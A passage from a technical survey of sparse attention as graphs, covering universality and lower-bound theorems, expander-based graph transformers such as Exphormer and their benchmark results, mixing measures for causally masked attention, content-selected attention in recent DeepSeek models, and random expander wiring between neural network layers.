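They show that the last condition is necessary, because if one token never attends to another, its output cannot depend on both. The other two conditions are there because the proof passes information along the chain from token to token.

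A simple window meets all three conditions, since the tokens in their text order form the chain. A star with more than two outer nodes has no Hamiltonian path, so neither theorem covers the other's case. Together, the theorems show that universality does not depend on short paths. Any two tokens in the star are at most two hops apart, while the ends of the text are n − 1 hops apart in the narrowest window. Both graphs are universal if the model can have as many layers as it needs.

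*A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how many attention layers universal approximation needs. It requires neither the star nor the Hamiltonian path, only that every token can reach every other within m attention layers, whose patterns may differ. Those m layers, with enough feed-forward layers, are then sufficient for universal approximation. With too few attention layers for every token to reach every other, approximation fails because some output does not depend on some input. By this result, full attention needs one attention layer, BigBird needs two, and the window in the table above needs 63.

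Their proof shows, without constructing codes, that if attention functions depend smoothly enough on their parameters, it is enough for the attention layers to keep the tokens of any two inputs distinct, which connectivity ensures. The result holds up to the symmetries of the pattern. Position encodings remove these symmetries, and a large random pattern almost certainly has none. The result does not cover the normalisation layers that real transformers use.

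The theorem does not establish how strongly one position affects another, or whether training would find such a solution. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) survey universality results in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* They conclude that universality survives many changes to the architecture as long as information can still travel globally, but that the theorems do not address optimisation.

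### What short paths cannot replace

A sparse model may need many more steps to do the same work. Zaheer and colleagues prove that a sparse transformer with a decoder can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, but their simulation takes more steps than one with full attention. At each step, the simulation has to find the symbol last written at a place on the tape. Full attention searches the whole history at once, while the sparse decoder compares the candidates one after another. Simulating 1,000 steps of the machine takes about 1,000 steps with full attention and 500,000 with the sparse pattern.

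The BigBird paper also gives a task on which every sparse pattern is slow. The input is a list of n unit vectors, and for each one the model has to find the vector furthest from it. A single layer of full attention can do this by using −u as the query for each vector u, and the vector itself as its key and value. The score −u·v is highest for the vector v that points most nearly in the opposite direction to u, and if the softmax is sharp enough to select only the top score, the layer returns that vector.

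The lower bound for sparse attention relies on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, an unproven but widely used assumption in complexity theory. Under this conjecture, no algorithm can decide in substantially less than n² time whether a list of n vectors of zeros and ones contains two whose dot product is zero. A solution to the furthest-vector task would answer this question with little extra work. If the vectors are short, a layer with about n edges takes about n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network of n^0.9 such layers would therefore answer the question in about n^1.9 steps, which contradicts the conjecture, so the number of layers must grow almost as fast as n.

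This argument does not depend on how the edges are arranged, so the bound applies equally to a window, a star, BigBird's combination and the best possible expander. It also applies to Exphormer, a later model that uses expander edges for graph-structured data, however large its spectral gap. Every pair of positions in BigBird is within two hops, but the task requires comparing about n²/2 pairs, and a short path between two positions does not mean they are compared. The universality theorems are consistent with this because they allow unlimited depth and precision, and with unlimited precision a hub can encode the whole text in one number.

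*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task closer to language. It generalises the induction head, an attention pattern that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and returns the token that followed it. In the k-hop version, the model repeats this lookup k times. These hops are links within the text, unrelated to the edges of the attention graph. For example, the model might start at the final a in the sequence c d b c a b a. The previous a was followed by b, so the 1-hop answer is b. The b before that one was followed by c, so the 2-hop answer is c. The c before that one was followed by d, so the 3-hop answer is d.

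A model that followed one link per layer would need about k layers. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with full attention needs only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, or 11 for k = 1,000, because the number of links followed can double with each layer. Once every position knows where its first link leads, it can look up the link stored there to learn where two links lead, then four, then eight. Under another standard conjecture, about distinguishing one long cycle from two shorter ones, no transformer of moderate width can do much better than log k layers. The transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained on the task followed the same threshold and learned a similar method.

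A path in the attention graph means only that information could travel between two positions within a certain number of layers. The computation that uses the information may take many more, because its depth depends on how many lookups have to follow one another. In full attention, for example, any two positions are one hop apart, but a computation with several sequential lookups still needs more than one layer.

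Doubling also requires each position to read from the position its link points to, which depends on the text, so a preset sparse pattern rarely has the needed edge. Global tokens provide an indirect route, but in BigBird the links of some 4,000 positions would all have to pass through 128 global tokens at once. Sanford and colleagues prove that Longformer cannot solve the task efficiently, and the same holds for several other computationally lighter designs, including recurrent networks.

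*Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes an exception, a design in which a query attends to the keys that most resemble it. An approximate nearest-neighbour search finds these keys without comparing every pair. The design solves the k-hop task with a number of layers proportional to log k and a width that grows more slowly than the length of the text. Its attention graph differs from text to text, so the hop distance between two positions is undefined until the model has processed the input.

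## Expander attention on graph-structured data

Some data, such as molecules, citation networks and images divided into regions, already has the form of a graph. In each message-passing layer of a graph neural network, every node updates its vector using the vectors of its neighbours in that graph. A graph transformer treats the nodes as tokens and lets them attend to one another, usually alongside message passing. Each node then belongs to both the input graph, which comes with the data, and the attention graph, which the designer chooses. Several designs since 2022 use expander edges to carry information that would travel too slowly through the input graph.

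### Why the input graph may need extra links

After L layers of message passing, a node's vector depends only on nodes within L hops. The Long Range Graph Benchmark (LRGB) has five datasets intended to test distant interactions. On average, its peptide molecules have 151 nodes, a distance of 21 hops between two nodes, and a diameter of 57 hops. In an eight-layer network, two nodes 21 hops apart cannot affect each other's vectors.

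Adding layers extends each node's reach, but the number of nodes within r hops can grow exponentially with r, while each node's vector keeps the same width. Compressing information from so many distant nodes into a fixed-width vector is called over-squashing.

*Expander Graph Propagation* (Deac, Lackenby and Veličković, 2022) compares the usual ways to help information travel between distant nodes. Adding a master node linked to every other node reduces the diameter to two, but a single vector must then carry all the long-distance traffic. Linking every pair of nodes removes that bottleneck, but the number of edges grows quadratically with the number of nodes. Rewiring the graph around its bottlenecks takes few edges but requires analysing each input graph first. An expander avoids these drawbacks and can be built from the number of nodes alone.

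### How Exphormer builds its attention graph

Shirzad, Velingker and colleagues (2023), in *EXPHORMER*, combine three kinds of edge:

- the edges of the input graph, in both directions;
- the edges of a random d-regular expander on the same nodes;
- edges from every node to a few added virtual nodes, which work like the global tokens in BigBird's extended version.

The program builds an expander of degree d from d/2 random permutations of the nodes. If a permutation sends node 2 to node 4 and node 4 to node 9, then node 4 gains links to nodes 2 and 9. Each permutation gives every node two links, so three permutations give a graph of degree 6. By Friedman's theorem, the graph is very likely to be almost Ramanujan when d is above 2, and the program discards any graph whose eigenvalues miss a chosen threshold. Shirzad and colleagues found degrees of 6 to 22 most effective. When they included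 virtual nodes, they used one to six.

One attention operation handles all three kinds of edge. Its score for an edge from j to i is

(W_E e_ij ⊙ W_K x_j) · (W_Q x_i),

where e_ij is a feature vector for the edge and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Input edges use the features supplied with the data, such as the type of a chemical bond. Expander edges and virtual-node edges use learned embeddings instead. These embeddings are the only thing that lets an attention head distinguish a real bond from a random link, because all the edges share the same weight matrices.

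Hop distance in the combined graph does not reflect this distinction. By the rough estimate used earlier for random graphs, a degree-6 expander on 151 nodes has a mean distance of about 3 hops, compared with 21 in the average peptide. Two atoms three hops apart in the combined graph may be chemically close or at opposite ends of the molecule.

In most of the experiments, the attention layer runs in parallel with a message-passing layer, and the model adds their outputs. This arrangement comes from GraphGPS, an earlier framework that originally used full attention.

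### How closely the expander approximates complete attention

On large graphs, sparse attention computes far fewer scores than full attention. The largest test graph, the citation network ogbn-arxiv, has 169,343 nodes and about 1.17 million edges. Full attention would compute 28.7 billion scores per head and layer, while attention over the input edges in both directions and a degree-6 expander computes about 3.3 million.

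Shirzad and colleagues justify the sparse pattern with a standard theorem about expanders. Let ε be the largest absolute value among the nontrivial eigenvalues, divided by d. Then for any assignment of a number f to each node,

(1 − ε) · (1/n) Σ_pairs (f_u − f_v)² ≤ (1/d) Σ_edges (f_u − f_v)² ≤ (1 + ε) · (1/n) Σ_pairs (f_u − f_v)²,

where the outer sums run over all pairs of nodes and the middle sum over the expander's edges. If f is 1 on a set of nodes and 0 elsewhere, each sum counts the edges that leave the set. The expander therefore reproduces every cut of the complete graph, after scaling, to within a factor of 1 ± ε.

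For any fixed ε, the number of edges grows only linearly with n, but the approximation is loose at the degrees used in practice. In a Ramanujan graph, ε can be as large as 2√(d − 1)/d, which is 0.75 for d = 6 and 0.42 for d = 22. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would require a degree of about 400. In seven of the fifteen test datasets, the average graph has fewer nodes than that. The theorem also weights all edges equally, whereas attention weights depend on the content of the nodes. It shows that the expander has no bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that sparse attention computes what full attention would.

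An expander's short diameter also means that a model needs fewer layers before every node can affect every other, but the models do not always have enough. The ogbn-arxiv model has three layers, an expander of degree 6 and no virtual nodes. Three hops along the expander edges reach at most 187 nodes, and any 6-regular graph with as many nodes as ogbn-arxiv has a diameter of at least 8. The model for PascalVOC-SP, in which the task is to label regions of an image, has four layers and an expander of degree 14 on about 479 nodes. Nearly all of those nodes lie within three hops of one another, so four layers are enough for nearly every pair.

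Exphormer is also a universal approximator, by the theorems discussed for BigBird, if it has at least one virtual node or if the expander contains a Hamiltonian path. Choosing permutations that each form a single cycle through all the nodes guarantees such a path. In the experiments, this variant scored almost the same as the ordinary one.

### What the experiments found

The table compares attention mechanisms within GraphGPS. Performer approximates full attention without computing every attention score. The model predicts the subject of an image in CIFAR10, the type of a program from its function calls in MalNet-Tiny, and the function of a peptide in Peptides-Func. Higher scores in the table are better.

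| Attention added to message passing | CIFAR10 | MalNet-Tiny | PascalVOC-SP | Peptides-Func |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.95 | 92.23 | 0.3016 | 0.6159 |
| BigBird | 70.48 | 92.34 | 0.2762 | 0.5854 |
| Performer | 70.67 | 92.64 | 0.3724 | 0.6475 |
| Full | 72.31 | 93.50 | 0.3736 | 0.6535 |
| Exphormer | 74.69 | 94.02 | 0.3975 | 0.6527 |

BigBird does worse than no attention on two of the four datasets. One likely reason is that its window depends on the order of the nodes, which is arbitrary in GraphGPS, so neighbours in the window may not be neighbours in the graph.

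Part of Exphormer's lead over full attention comes from differences in other model settings. On CIFAR10, the gap in the table is 2.4 points, but it fell to 1.2 points (74.75 against 73.53) when Shirzad and colleagues gave both models the same depth, width and position encoding. Exphormer was also slightly slower there, taking 115 seconds per pass through the training data against 104 for full attention, because the graphs have only about 118 nodes. On MalNet-Tiny, where some graphs have 5,000 nodes, Exphormer took 25 seconds and full attention took 94.

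Full attention did not fit in memory on ogbn-arxiv. Message passing alone scored 71.35%, adding virtual nodes raised this to 72.22%, and adding expander edges instead raised it to 72.44%. The difference between virtual nodes and expander edges is smaller than the standard deviation of the expander result (0.28).

Shirzad and colleagues removed one kind of edge at a time to measure what each contributes. They kept the parallel message-passing layers, so even the models without input edges in their attention still used the input graph.

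| Dataset | No input edges | No expander edges | No virtual nodes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 74.62 | 74.53 | 74.68 | 74.69 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 92.64 | 94.02 | 92.48 | 92.06 |
| PATTERN | 86.59 | 86.70 | 86.14 | 86.74 |
| PascalVOC-SP | 0.3708 | 0.3588 | 0.3975 | 0.3682 |
| Peptides-Struct (lower is better) | 0.2631 | 0.2481 | 0.2655 | 0.2643 |
| Amazon Computer | 90.34 | 91.48 | 91.59 | 91.43 |

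The complete design was best on only two of the six datasets, and the four versions performed almost the same on CIFAR10. Expander edges clearly helped on PascalVOC-SP, where the best model had no virtual nodes. The best models on MalNet-Tiny and Peptides-Struct had no expander edges.

The hyperparameter tables show the same division. Of the fifteen final models, seven use expander edges without virtual nodes and four use both. The tables list no expander degree for the other four, which are the models for MalNet-Tiny, both peptide tasks and PCQM-Contact (predicting contacts within a molecule). On those datasets, Exphormer's results apparently support the use of virtual nodes as hubs rather than the use of an expander.

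Shirzad and colleagues suggest two reasons. A virtual node can become a bottleneck when many nodes depend on it, which would explain why it hurts performance on image graphs. Expander edges are easy to confuse with real ones. In MalNet-Tiny the node and edge features carry little information, so the model depends on the shape of the input graph, and the random expander edges obscure that shape.

### A fixed expander from matrices

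Deac and colleagues use a deterministic expander and keep it separate from the input graph. Their network alternates between layers that pass messages along the input graph's edges and layers that pass them along the expander's edges.

Like the algebraic Ramanujan graphs described earlier, the expander is a Cayley graph, which is built from a group. Its nodes are the elements of SL(2, Zₙ), the 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 whose entries are integers modulo n. Two fixed matrices define the edges, one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the other with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each node is connected to its products with these two matrices and their inverses, so every node has degree 4. For n = 3, the graph has 24 nodes, and no two are more than 4 hops apart. Any 4-regular graph of that size must have a diameter of at least 3, because at most 17 nodes lie within two hops of any node.

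The number of nodes is n³ multiplied by (1 − 1/p²) for each prime p that divides n. The sizes therefore jump from 24 to 48, 120, 144 and 336, and seldom match the size of the input graph. A theorem of Selberg's implies that the spectral gap stays above a fixed positive value for every n, so there is no need to check the eigenvalues.

An earlier theory attributed over-squashing to edges with negative curvature. Curvature is low when an edge has few triangles and squares around it. Every edge in these Cayley graphs has a curvature of −1 when n is at least 5, but Deac and colleagues argue that the earlier theorem applies only to curvatures close to −2. They also prove, using a related definition of curvature, that only finitely many graphs with a given maximum degree and minimum expansion have no negatively curved edges. Any large enough sparse expander must therefore have some.

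The Cayley graph looks like a tree around each node, up to a radius proportional to log n, but it has none of a tree's bottlenecks. A node's neighborhood within that radius is therefore not enough to tell the two kinds of graph apart.

### Choosing edges by learned attention

Exphormer's memory use still grows with the number of edges multiplied by the width of the network. Its successor, Spexphormer, reduces the number of edges further. In *Even Sparser Graph Transformers*, Shirzad, Lin and colleagues (2024) first train a narrow network on the full Exphormer graph. They then use that network's attention scores to choose which connections to keep, and train a wider network on the resulting, much sparser graph. The method depends on the narrow network's scores resembling those of a wide one, and the paper gives theoretical conditions under which they do.

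The expander then mainly supplies candidate edges. After training selects among them, the original graph's eigenvalue guarantees no longer automatically apply, and hop distances depend on what the narrow network learned.

### Three tests from 2026

Three papers from 2026 each change one part of Exphormer's design. In *TGSBM*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drop the virtual nodes. Their model predicts missing links in a network by assigning nodes to overlapping communities, and its attention uses only input edges and a random expander. They argue that virtual nodes create bottlenecks, whereas expander edges spread long-distance connections evenly.

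Removing the expander edges lowered the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a true link above a false one, from 97.20% to 95.42% on the citation network Citeseer and from 99.34% to 98.62% on Pubmed. Removing the input edges from the attention lowered it more, by 2.34 and 1.23 points. The expander edges therefore help, though on Pubmed removing a statistical prior on the communities, which has nothing to do with connectivity, lowered AUC slightly more, by 0.85 points. Yang and colleagues did not test a version with virtual nodes or compare their model with Exphormer, so the experiment does not show that expander edges are the better choice.

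*HopFormer* (Yun, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) lets each attention head attend to everything within a set hop radius, without adding artificial links. The model also treats each edge of the input graph as a token between its two endpoints, so two hops in its attention rule correspond to one hop in the input graph. With four heads, the hyperparameter search covered radii of 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48.

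HopFormer beat Exphormer on all twelve datasets on which Exphormer ran, but Exphormer's scores are suspiciously low. It scored 0.4003 on Peptides-Func, compared with 0.6527 in its own paper, which is higher than HopFormer's 0.6467. Yun and colleagues used the same codebase and search procedure for every model. This is fair in principle, but the search may have missed settings that Exphormer needs.

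They conclude that global attention is often unnecessary, particularly on small-world graphs. But in a small-world graph, a modest radius covers most of the nodes, and the larger radii in the search would cover all of them. Good results on such graphs show that attention was local only if the chosen radii were small compared with the typical distance between nodes.

The third paper, *NearFormer* (Parviz, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026), replaces random links with links between similar nodes. It measures similarity by the nodes' features or, where these are uninformative, by their coordinates in the low-frequency eigenvectors of the input graph. The program randomly divides the nodes into bins, and each node links to the k most similar nodes in a randomly assigned bin. With 1,024 nodes, k = 2 and the default settings, there are 50 bins of about 20 nodes, so each node links to the two most similar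 of about 20 random candidates. This is roughly equivalent to choosing two at random from the 100 nodes most similar to it.

The main test uses k = 2 for every method and varies K, the size of the neighbourhood the links come from. In LRIM-32, a physics task on a 32 × 32 lattice, the model predicts how much the energy changes if one spin flips.

| Extra links | LRIM-32 (log error, lower is better) | PascalVOC-SP | COCO-SP |
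|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearest neighbours | −4.248 | 0.3861 | 0.3388 |
| NearFormer, K = 25 | −4.982 | 0.3965 | 0.3454 |
| NearFormer, K = 100 | −5.241 | 0.4012 | 0.3490 |
| Exphormer, degree 2 | −4.173 | 0.3794 | 0.3352 |

Choosing from a wider neighbourhood helps on all three tasks. The comparison with Exphormer is much weaker evidence, because a random graph of degree 2 is not an expander. It is built from a single permutation, which splits 1,024 nodes into seven or eight separate cycles on average. As the two constructions are described, NearFormer also gets up to twice as many links, because each node both chooses two neighbours and receives links from the nodes that choose it.

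Exphormer's published results are a fairer comparison. On PascalVOC-SP, Exphormer scored 0.3975 with a degree-14 expander, while NearFormer scored 0.4012 with only about four extra links per node. The scores differ by about one standard deviation, so choosing links by similarity seems to save edges more clearly than it improves accuracy. A version of NearFormer that learns weights for the extra links scored 0.4058.

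All three versions of NearFormer did worse than Exphormer on the peptide tasks. On Peptides-Func, the best version scored 0.6025 and Exphormer scored 0.6527. Exphormer's models for these tasks apparently contain no expander edges, so this result favours virtual nodes over near neighbours but is not evidence about random links.

### Did the gains come from tuning?

Most of these comparisons rely on LRGB. In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) argued that the original LRGB experiments used poorly tuned message-passing networks. After basic tuning of these networks, the advantage of graph transformers shrank, and it disappeared on the two peptide tasks. They also found that the image datasets' input features had not been normalised, as is standard, and that the code for scoring PCQM-Contact was flawed.

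The objection weakens the claim that Exphormer outperforms message passing on LRGB, because Shirzad and colleagues compared it with the original baseline scores. Parviz and colleagues still used the same scores in 2026. The HopFormer results suggest how large such effects can be. Exphormer's score on Peptides-Func differs by 0.25 between two papers, while in the Exphormer paper that score differs from full attention's by less than 0.001.

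Exphormer's ablations, however, do not depend on baselines from other papers, because they compare different edges within the same framework. On PascalVOC-SP, input edges with an expander scored 0.3975 and input edges with virtual nodes scored 0.3588, a gap of about ten standard deviations. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but the objection gives no particular reason to expect tuning to help the virtual nodes more than the expander.

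The LRIM benchmark addresses the objection more directly, because distant nodes demonstrably matter in it. Its energy formula fixes how strongly each distant spin affects the answer. On the harder version, full attention did best on the 16 × 16 lattice but ran out of memory from 64 × 64 upwards. NearFormer had the lowest error on every lattice from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256, and it beat message-passing networks by a wide margin at the largest size. The benefit of sparse long-range links can therefore be more than a tuning artefact. However, the Exphormer in the matched LRIM test had degree 2, so the test does not show how well a true expander would do.

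## Attention that only looks backwards

BigBird and the graph transformers have their whole input from the start, so a position may attend to anything in it. Language models that generate text use a causal mask, so every edge of their attention graph runs from an earlier position to a later one.

This restriction comes from training, where the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once, so a text of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 training examples in one pass. If position 400 could attend to position 401, the model could copy the answer. The mask also saves computation during generation. New tokens cannot change the vectors at earlier positions, so the program computes each position's keys and values once and stores them in the KV cache for reuse.

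### Why the spectral gap stops working

The usual definition of expansion fails on such a graph. If S is the last half of the positions, no edge leads from S to the rest of the graph, so the edge expansion is zero for every causal mask, including full attention. Ignoring edge directions gives a positive number, but it counts paths that no signal can follow.

The eigenvalues fail too, as Vitvitskyi, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?*, point out. They describe a random walk that leaves each position along a randomly chosen outgoing edge. Its walk matrix W has the entry

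W_ij = 1/(number of edges leaving j) if an edge runs from j to i, and 0 otherwise.

Every position also has an edge to itself. With the positions in text order, the walk's transition matrix has only zeros above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the probability that the walk stays at that position. The spectrum therefore depends on how many edges leave each position, but not on where they lead.

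Two graphs can have the same eigenvalues but very different hop distances. In a line graph, each position has an edge to itself and one to the next position. In a forward star, each position has an edge to itself and one to the last position. Both matrices have the eigenvalue 1 once and the eigenvalue 1/2 repeated n − 1 times. But the first token is n − 1 hops from the last in the line graph and only one hop from it in the star.

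### Averaged mixing time

Vitvitskyi and colleagues propose two measures to replace the gap. The first is how long the random walk takes to reach the last position, τ. If τ is the only position without an edge to a later one, every walk eventually ends there, so the stationary distribution π puts all its probability on τ. The averaged mixing time is the smallest t for which

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖Wᵗeᵢ − π‖₁ < 1/4,

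where eᵢ is a walk that starts at position i. The distance in this formula is twice the probability that the walk has not arrived. In their derivations, Vitvitskyi and colleagues apply the threshold of 1/4 to the probability itself, and the figures below do the same. The stricter reading would raise the line graph's result from about 3n/2 to about 7n/4 without changing how it grows.

On the line graph, the walk stays or advances with equal probability, so after t steps it has advanced t/2 positions on average. A walk that has advanced X positions has arrived if it started at one of the last X + 1 positions. The average share of walks that have arrived is therefore about (t/2 + 1)/n, which passes three quarters when t is near 3n/2.

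Under full attention, a walk i hops from the end of the text, counted along the line, is equally likely to jump to any distance from 0 to i. Each step therefore halves its expected distance. The walk starts (n − 1)/2 hops from the end on average, so after t steps its expected distance is (n − 1)/2^(t+1). The probability that it hasn't arrived is at most that number, so the mixing time grows only with log n.

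Both cases can be computed directly for eight positions. On the line, the average probability of not having arrived is 0.258 after ten steps and 0.207 after eleven. Under full attention, it is 0.66 after one step, 0.44 after two, 0.27 after three and 0.16 after four.

| Graph | Mixing time, n = 8 | Mixing time, n = 1,024 | Minimax fidelity, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 11 | 1,535 | 23% |
| Fully connected | 4 | at most 11 | 12.5% |
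| Forward star | 2 | 2 | 14% |

The star beats full attention because it has no edges that divert the walk from the last position. Vitvitskyi and colleagues still reject it, because a language model must predict at every position, and in the star every position except the last receives only its own input.

### Minimax fidelity

The second measure, in the last column, is how much of a token's information survives the journey. It assumes that each position repeatedly replaces its value with the plain average of the values on its incoming edges. The matrix Δ describes one such step:

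Δ_ij = 1/(number of edges entering i) if an edge runs from j to i, and 0 otherwise.

After t steps, the entry of Δᵗ in row τ and column i is the weight of token i's original value in the last position. The minimax fidelity takes the best step for each token and then the worst-served token:

minᵢ maxₜ (Δᵗ)_τi.

Under full attention, the last position averages the whole text in its first step, which gives every token a weight of at least 1/n. The weight of the second-to-last token never rises above 1/n, because further averaging dilutes it. The minimax fidelity is therefore 1/n, or 12.5% for eight positions.

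On the line with eight positions, the second token, six hops from the end, has the lowest peak weight at the last position. It peaks at 924/4096, or about 23%, after eleven or twelve steps. (The published formula gives 21% because it treats the first position as if it also had an earlier neighbour.) Multiplying this lowest peak by the number of positions, n, gives a normalised score, which is 1 for full attention and grows like √(n/π) for the line. At 1,024 positions the line scores about 18, but the second token needs about 2,000 steps to reach its peak, far more than any model has layers.

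Plain averaging is a pessimistic assumption, because a trained attention head can put nearly all its weight on one token and pass that token's value on almost unchanged. So 1/n is not a limit on what full attention can do. Vitvitskyi and colleagues intend their measures for comparing graphs with similar numbers of incoming edges, with full attention mainly as a reference point.

### Graphs found by search

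An obvious way to get short paths is to put an expander's nodes in a random order and point every edge forwards. The resulting graph and a random graph with a fixed number of incoming edges per position each did worse than full attention on both measures.

Suppose each position receives links from eight earlier positions chosen at random. Positions near the end have few later positions to link to. About one position in nine has no link to any later position, so its information can't reach the end of the text. The window in BigBird's pattern prevents this by always linking neighbouring positions.

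Vitvitskyi and colleagues next tried a graph that favours recent positions. The program works backwards from each position, links to each earlier one with probability 1 − p, and stops after a fixed number of links. The best value they found was p = 0.2, which skips only a fifth of the candidates on average. Ten links then reach back only about a dozen positions, so the graph is close to a window and mixes slowly.

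They then used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly proposes programs and an automatic evaluator keeps the best, to maximise minimax fidelity while keeping the mixing time below 2 log₂ n. The best program divides the text into about log n consecutive blocks and links every position in one block to every position in the next. With 1,024 positions, there are ten blocks of about 100. A walk advances one block at almost every step, and each position averages about 100 values instead of up to 1,024.

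The number of links per position in this graph still grew almost in proportion to n, so Vitvitskyi and colleagues replaced the full connections between blocks with random bipartite expanders. The graph also worked well only for the last block, because positions within a block had almost no links to one another. To fix this, they filled each block with a smaller copy of the whole graph, then did the same to the blocks inside each copy. They prove that the mixing time of the resulting graph grows no faster than log² n / log log n, provided that a fixed share of each position's links leads to the next block at every level.

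To test the measures, they trained small attention models with different masks on sequences of up to 256 items and tested them on up to 1,024. The three tasks were to report the category of the largest item, to report the category of the second largest, and to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The searched graph was generally the best of the sparse graphs. It tied with a version of the recency-biased graph on the largest-item task and was clearly ahead on the other two. On the odd-or-even task, it matched full attention with far fewer edges.

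The performance ranking of the sparse graphs is consistent with the measures, but the evidence is thin because it covers only a few graphs on three artificial tasks. The best-performing sparse graph also came from a search that optimised those same measures. That graph scored higher than full attention on fidelity, yet the two performed equally well on the odd-or-even task.

### What current language models use

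The searched graph shows that fixed random links can work under a causal mask. However, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven high-performing open-weight models as of 22 September 2026, and none of the designs it summarises uses random links. One common arrangement mixes windows with full attention. For example, MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 60 sliding-window layers and 10 global-attention layers. MiniMax-M3 instead has 3 dense layers and 57 sparse ones.

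The Chinese company DeepSeek selects links by content. In its model V3.2, a small component called the lightning indexer compares the current token t with each earlier token s and computes the score

I_ts = Σⱼ w_tj · ReLU(q_tj · k_s),

where j runs over the indexer's heads, q_tj and w_tj come from token t, k_s comes from token s, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, that is one in 64. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but each score is much cheaper than full attention.

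According to its report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek began with a model that used full attention. For 1,000 steps, it trained only the indexer to reproduce the model's own attention weights, so the sparse links initially imitated full attention. It then trained the whole model on about 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on. The resulting model performed about as well as its dense predecessor, and scored four points higher on one independent test of long-text reasoning.

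DeepSeek's next generation also compresses the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two types of layer that do this, both with a sliding window for recent tokens. One type merges every few tokens into a single entry and selects the highest-scoring entries. The other merges far more tokens per entry and reads all the earlier entries. The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a text of about a million tokens, the heavily compressed layers read some 8,000 entries, which puts every earlier token one hop away, though only as part of a summary.

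V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, drops the heavily compressed layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that all 40 layers have a sliding window and all but the first two also select distant entries by content. Some of these layers make their own selection, and others reuse an earlier layer's. In the second half of the network, the first selecting layer scores the whole text and also shortlists positions (16,384, for example) from which later layers select. Unlike V3.2, this model was trained with sparse attention from the start.

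So none of the documented models still uses fixed random links. This conclusion does not cover companies that keep their architectures private.

Hardware may explain part of this. Tomczak and Kuppannagari (2025) note in *Longer Attention Span* that common programs for sparse attention either compute every score and discard most of them or skip only blocks that contain no links. If one link in 100 is present at random, nearly every block of 64 by 64 positions contains at least one, so skipping empty blocks saves almost no work. They wrote software that computes only the links in the mask, whatever its shape. On a text of about two million tokens, it ran 4.5 times as fast as a leading dense program.

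But DeepSeek's selected tokens can also be scattered across the text, and the company built the software to fetch them. A more likely reason is that selection finds useful tokens more reliably than random links do. If the answer to a question is in one token out of 131,072, 2,048 random links have a 1 in 64 chance of including it, while a good indexer links to it directly.

### Hop distance when the text determines the links

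When a model selects links by content, hops can be counted on either of two graphs. The first contains every link the model could select. Any earlier token might score highly enough, so this graph is complete and all its distances are one. The second contains only the links the model selects on a particular text. Its distances vary more, but they apply only to that text.

The links also depend on the layer. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the indexer in DeepSeek's original design selects independently at every layer, so a signal can use a link only at the layer where it exists. If layer 10 links b to c and layer 30 links a to b, nothing travels from a to c along these links, because the signal from a reaches b after the link to c has passed. In the second half of V4.1-Flash's network, the keys and values for distant tokens all come from the output of layer 20, so information a position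 takes in after that layer can reach other positions only through the windows. In practice, the windows carry information a much shorter distance than their combined length suggests.

Learned selection also doesn't guarantee the reach that random links do. If every position in V3.2 drew its 2,048 links at random, two layers would connect the last of 131,072 positions to about 97% of the text. The indexer may instead choose many of the same tokens for different positions, in which case two layers would reach less of the text.

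Editing the text can also change the graph. Suppose a researcher replaces a word that has no link to a given position, and the new word scores high enough to enter that position's top 2,048. The new word gains a link and another token loses one, so the output may change for both reasons. A missing link therefore shows only that the token's value was not read on that text, and a different word in the same place might have been one hop away.

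## Expander and random wiring between layers of neurons

The connections between layers of neurons stay the same for every input, unlike attention links selected by content, and a designer can fix a sparse pattern before training. This makes hop distance easy to calculate. It is harder to find out whether the pattern itself affects how well the network learns, or whether only the number of connections matters.

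### Counting weights and layers

Any bipartite graph defines a sparse linear layer. The nodes on one side are the inputs, the nodes on the other are the outputs, and each edge carries one weight. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, a dense layer has 1,048,576 weights. If each output connects to only 32 inputs, the layer has 32,768 weights, or 3.1% as many.

Convolutional layers, which are common in image models, work the same way. They represent an image as a stack of grids called channels and compute each output value from a small window of the input channels. If the nodes are channels and the window is 3 × 3, each edge carries nine weights, so the sparse layer has 294,912 weights instead of about 9.4 million.

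If several of these layers are stacked and each output is wired to 32 randomly chosen inputs, an output depends on 32 units one layer back. Two layers back, 1,024 paths lead to a layer of 1,024 units, but many paths end at the same unit, so the output depends on only about 64% of them. Three layers back, the chance of missing any particular unit is about one in a billion. There are only about a million pairs of inputs and outputs, so three layers almost certainly connect them all. From that depth on, the wiring alone no longer rules out any input as a cause of any output.

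### Deep Expander Networks

*Deep Expander Networks* (Prabhu, Varma and Namboodiri, 2017) builds image models called X-Nets from random layers of this kind. Each output channel connects to D input channels, chosen at random before training and then kept fixed. Random bipartite graphs are very likely to be expanders, so the program does not check the eigenvalues.

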